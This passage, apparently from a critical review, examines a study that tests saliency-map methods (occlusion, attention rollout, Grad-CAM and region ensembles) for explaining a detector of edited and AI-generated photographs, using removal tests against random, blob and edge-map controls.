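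To pass, a method needed a paired advantage over the best control with a 95% interval entirely above zero. The best control was taken to be the blob or the edge map, whichever scored higher, for localisation, and the random map for the removal test. The random map did score highest of the three controls on the generated photographs, but the blob's average was slightly higher on the edited ones, so the removal test was somewhat easier to pass there than it would have been against the best control.

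### High overlap, little effect

These are the results for the three controls and six of the methods. Bold marks a removal result whose interval excludes zero:

| Map | Removal, edited | Removal, generated | Pixel average precision, edited | Pointing game, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 7.5% |
| Centred blob | +0.037 | **−0.058** | 0.462 | 56.0% |
| Edge map | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 | 65.0% |
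| Occlusion | **+0.176** | **+0.113** | 0.256 | 60.5% |
| Attention rollout | **+0.159** | **+0.078** | 0.360 | 42.0% |
| Region ensemble | **+0.155** | **+0.059** | 0.466 | 44.0% |
| Integrated gradients | **+0.119** | **+0.069** | 0.180 | 17.0% |
| Pooling decomposition | **+0.045** | **+0.052** | 0.138 | 24.0% |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 | **−0.042** | 0.112 | 9.8% |

The region ensemble combines three of the team's methods and assigns values to segments that follow the outlines of objects. Pooling decomposition, another of their methods, divides the encoder's final summary of the photograph among that photograph's patches.

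The blob scored higher than occlusion on pixel average precision, 0.462 to 0.256, but lower in the removal test. There, occlusion's advantage over random was 0.176 (interval 0.139 to 0.220) and the blob's was 0.037 (interval −0.055 to 0.098). Pooling decomposition beat the random map in the removal test but overlapped the edits less than random noise did.

The blob scores well on overlap because many edits lie near the middle of the photograph. Its lead also depends on edit size. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the blob scored 0.290 and the region ensemble 0.336. On the eight with the largest edits, which cover more than 35% of the photograph, the blob scored 0.925 and the region ensemble 0.743.

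Overlap with the edit is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness here, because the detector classified 125 of the 200 edited photographs as real. A faithful map of those verdicts need not outline the edit. The team also calculated pixel average precision with a score of zero for every photograph the detector missed, which gave averages of 0.200 for the region ensemble and 0.175 for the blob. On the 75 photographs the detector caught, the averages must therefore be about 0.53 and 0.47. The ensemble's lead over the blob was larger on those photographs than on the full set scored without the zeros, where it was 0.004. The study gives no interval for this difference.

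The edge map did best in the pointing game among the maps that the team could score on every photograph. RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the detector's score, reached 80%, but on only five photographs, because its maps for the other 195 had no positive values. Those maps still ranked the patches, so the team could include RISE in the removal test, where it had the largest advantage on edited photographs, at 0.177.

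On the generated photographs, blurring the middle lowered the score less than blurring random patches. Traces of a generator can be anywhere in such a picture, so the middle has no special importance. The blob's compact shape may matter too, and blurring a compact region in a random position would have helped to separate the effect of shape from that of position.

None of the three Grad-CAM variants had a clear advantage on either set. Grad-CAM does better on some other detectors. In *EviDet*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the highest-ranked patches from images classified by their own detector. The probability of "fake" fell by 0.505 with an attention map, 0.176 with Grad-CAM and 0.054 with random patches. But Grad-CAM did worse than random when they kept only the highest-ranked patches, a test in which a smaller drop is better. The probability fell by 0.263 with Grad-CAM's patches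 and 0.062 with random ones. The attention map was clearly better than Grad-CAM in both tests, as it was on the edited photographs in Kuturin and colleagues' study.

### A map that ignores the verdict

Attention rollout had the third-largest advantage in the removal test on both sets of photographs. It multiplies the encoder's attention weights across layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final summary. It does not use the small network on top, which is the only part the team trained to recognise fakes, so replacing that network with a random one would leave the map unchanged.

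The map can still identify patches that affect the score. If the encoder relies heavily on a patch, blurring it changes the summary, which can change almost any score calculated from it. But a cat detector that used this encoder would have the same map. A moderator who read the map as "this part looks AI-made" would be misreading it, even though it clearly outperformed the random map.

This is a good reason to use a randomisation test alongside a removal test. Kuturin and colleagues' protocol includes a version of the label test that retrains only the top network, but this test covers just ten photographs. They did not build a test that randomises the encoder layer by layer.

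### Why the earlier detector gave a different verdict

The earlier detector, the one that had learned to recognise the conversion software, classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. No map beat the random one on those photographs:

| | Earlier detector | Selected detector |
|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs classified as real | 96 of 100 | 125 of 200 |
| Maps that beat random, edited | 0 of 13 | 12 of 17 |
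| Maps that beat random, generated | 2 of 13 | 8 of 17 |
| Occlusion's advantage, edited | −0.18 (−0.57 to 0.23) | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) |
| Occlusion's advantage, generated | 0.25 (−0.04 to 0.51) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout's advantage, edited | 0.24 (−0.04 to 0.56) | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) |
| Attention rollout's advantage, generated | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.31) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |

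The two successes on the earlier detector are about as many as chance would produce in 26 comparisons. Kuturin and colleagues attribute the lack of other successes on edited photographs to the detector's output, which was negative and nearly constant. If the score hardly responds to the picture, a removal test has little change to measure.

The larger sample of edited photographs can't explain much of the difference. Doubling the number of photographs should make an interval about 1.4 times narrower, but the interval for occlusion became about ten times narrower. It also became six times narrower on the generated photographs, where both runs used 60.

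The attention rollout results show most clearly that the difference in results came from the detector. Both detectors use the same unchanged encoder, so attention rollout should give the same map of a photograph for both. Its average advantage was higher on the earlier detector, but the interval was so wide that it included zero. Someone who saw only that run might have concluded that attention rollout was no better than noise.

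The study concludes that the detector determines how saliency methods rank, but it provides better evidence that the detector determines whether a ranking can be measured. On the edited photographs, occlusion moved from second worst of the 13 shared maps on the earlier detector to second best on the later one, but the differences on the earlier detector were too uncertain to establish any order. On the generated photographs, the average scores put the 13 maps in a similar order for both detectors, and the bottom six were in exactly the same order.

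The shared encoder may have kept the order stable. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the order changed much more between networks with different designs. They ranked eight saliency methods with removal tests and compared the rankings for pairs of networks on the same photographs. Only two of 18 comparisons had a rank correlation above 0.8. Rankings from different stages of one network's training were almost identical.

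A single method can also be more faithful on some inputs than on others. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested Grad-CAM on a detector of faked faces, using fakes from 20 generators. For each image, Biswas removed one patch at a time and correlated the change in the detector's probability that the image was fake with the patch's value in the map. This correlation tended to be higher for generators whose fakes the detector recognised better (*r* = 0.94). An ordinary deletion test had ranked the generators in the opposite order, because the detector's probability was already close to 1 on the fakes it recognised best. Using the raw score instead of the probability, as Kuturin and colleagues did, reduces that problem.

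### From blur to the mean colour

The team also changed the fill on the earlier detector, from blur to the mean of each colour channel. They used all 368 edited photographs for blur and 120 of them for the mean colour. Here are the average advantages over the random map, with the intervals for the mean colour:

| Map | Blur | Mean colour |
|---|---|---|
| Object region | −0.755 | +2.359 (−0.15 to 6.56) |
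| Region ensemble | −0.835 | +1.798 (−0.46 to 5.42) |
| Compact region | −1.055 | +0.781 (−0.30 to 2.27) |
| Centred blob | −0.761 | +1.412 (−0.25 to 3.85) |
| Edge map | +0.204 | −0.659 (−2.89 to 0.74) |

The object region method blurs one segment of the photograph at a time and records the drop in score. The compact region method searches for a small connected area whose removal has most of the possible effect. Both are part of the region ensemble, and the averages for all three methods changed from negative to positive. The smaller sample does not explain the change, because the averages with blur were also negative on the 120 shared photographs.

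The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the intervals for all the region methods include zero with either fill. With the mean colour, object region beat the random map on only 53 of 120 photographs, and its median advantage was −0.077. The average was positive because a few photographs had very large values, which may be a result of the scaling. An average advantage above 2 is more than twice the difference between the detector's scores for the intact photograph and the completely filled one. If the earlier detector gave both nearly the same score, the formula would divide by a number close to zero and turn small changes into very large ones.

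The centred blob's average changed sign too, although its map doesn't depend on the detector. The edge map's average moved in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore no evidence that the region methods became more faithful with the new fill. There is stronger evidence for the wider concern about fills, such as Picard and colleagues' experiments.

### Which results hold up

Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat the mean-colour test on the selected detector, so every removal result for that detector comes from blurring. They acknowledge that this favours occlusion, which works by blurring patches. Integrated gradients had a similar advantage because its reference input was a blurred photograph. But attention rollout and SmoothGrad, which use no blur, also clearly beat the random map on both sets, so the match between method and fill can't explain all the successes. Still, none of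 the twelve maps has yet met the team's own standard of an advantage with more than one fill.

The choice of control also makes the count of twelve less certain. Four of those maps had average advantages between 0.045 and 0.065 on the edited photographs, not far above the blob's 0.037. The study gives no paired intervals against the blob, but the blob's own interval is so wide that these four might not have beaten it. Occlusion, RISE, attention rollout and the region ensemble all beat the blob by more than 0.11.

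The intervals may also be slightly too narrow, because the main run did not resample whole scenes. Widening them by 63.7%, the largest correction on the team's localisation scores, would still leave all twelve above zero, though pooling decomposition's only barely.

The sample of 60 generated photographs is small, and the blob's result there is the most fragile. Its interval, −0.120 to −0.002, barely excludes zero, and the team did not correct for testing so many maps. It is safer to say that the blob showed no advantage than that it was worse than random. The eight positive results are too many to attribute to chance, but their exact order is uncertain.

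The masks show where each tool was meant to make changes, but the tools often changed other areas too. For the 183 photographs with inserted objects, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask. For the two tools that repainted regions, the figures were 1.14% and 0.19%. A map could therefore lose points for marking a real change. This makes the absolute localisation scores unreliable, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the blob and occlusion, since the team scored both against the same masks. The finding that good overlap doesn't guarantee a good removal score is therefore fairly secure.

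The team ran no study with human users, so nobody knows whether any of these maps would help moderators make better decisions. The team would show moderators a version of the region ensemble, offered "as a localiser, not an explanation". Over all the edits, the ensemble only matched the blob. On small edits, covering 1% to 5% of the photograph, which the team considers more realistic, it beat the blob by 0.098 in pixel average precision (interval 0.026 to 0.169), but that result comes from the earlier detector.
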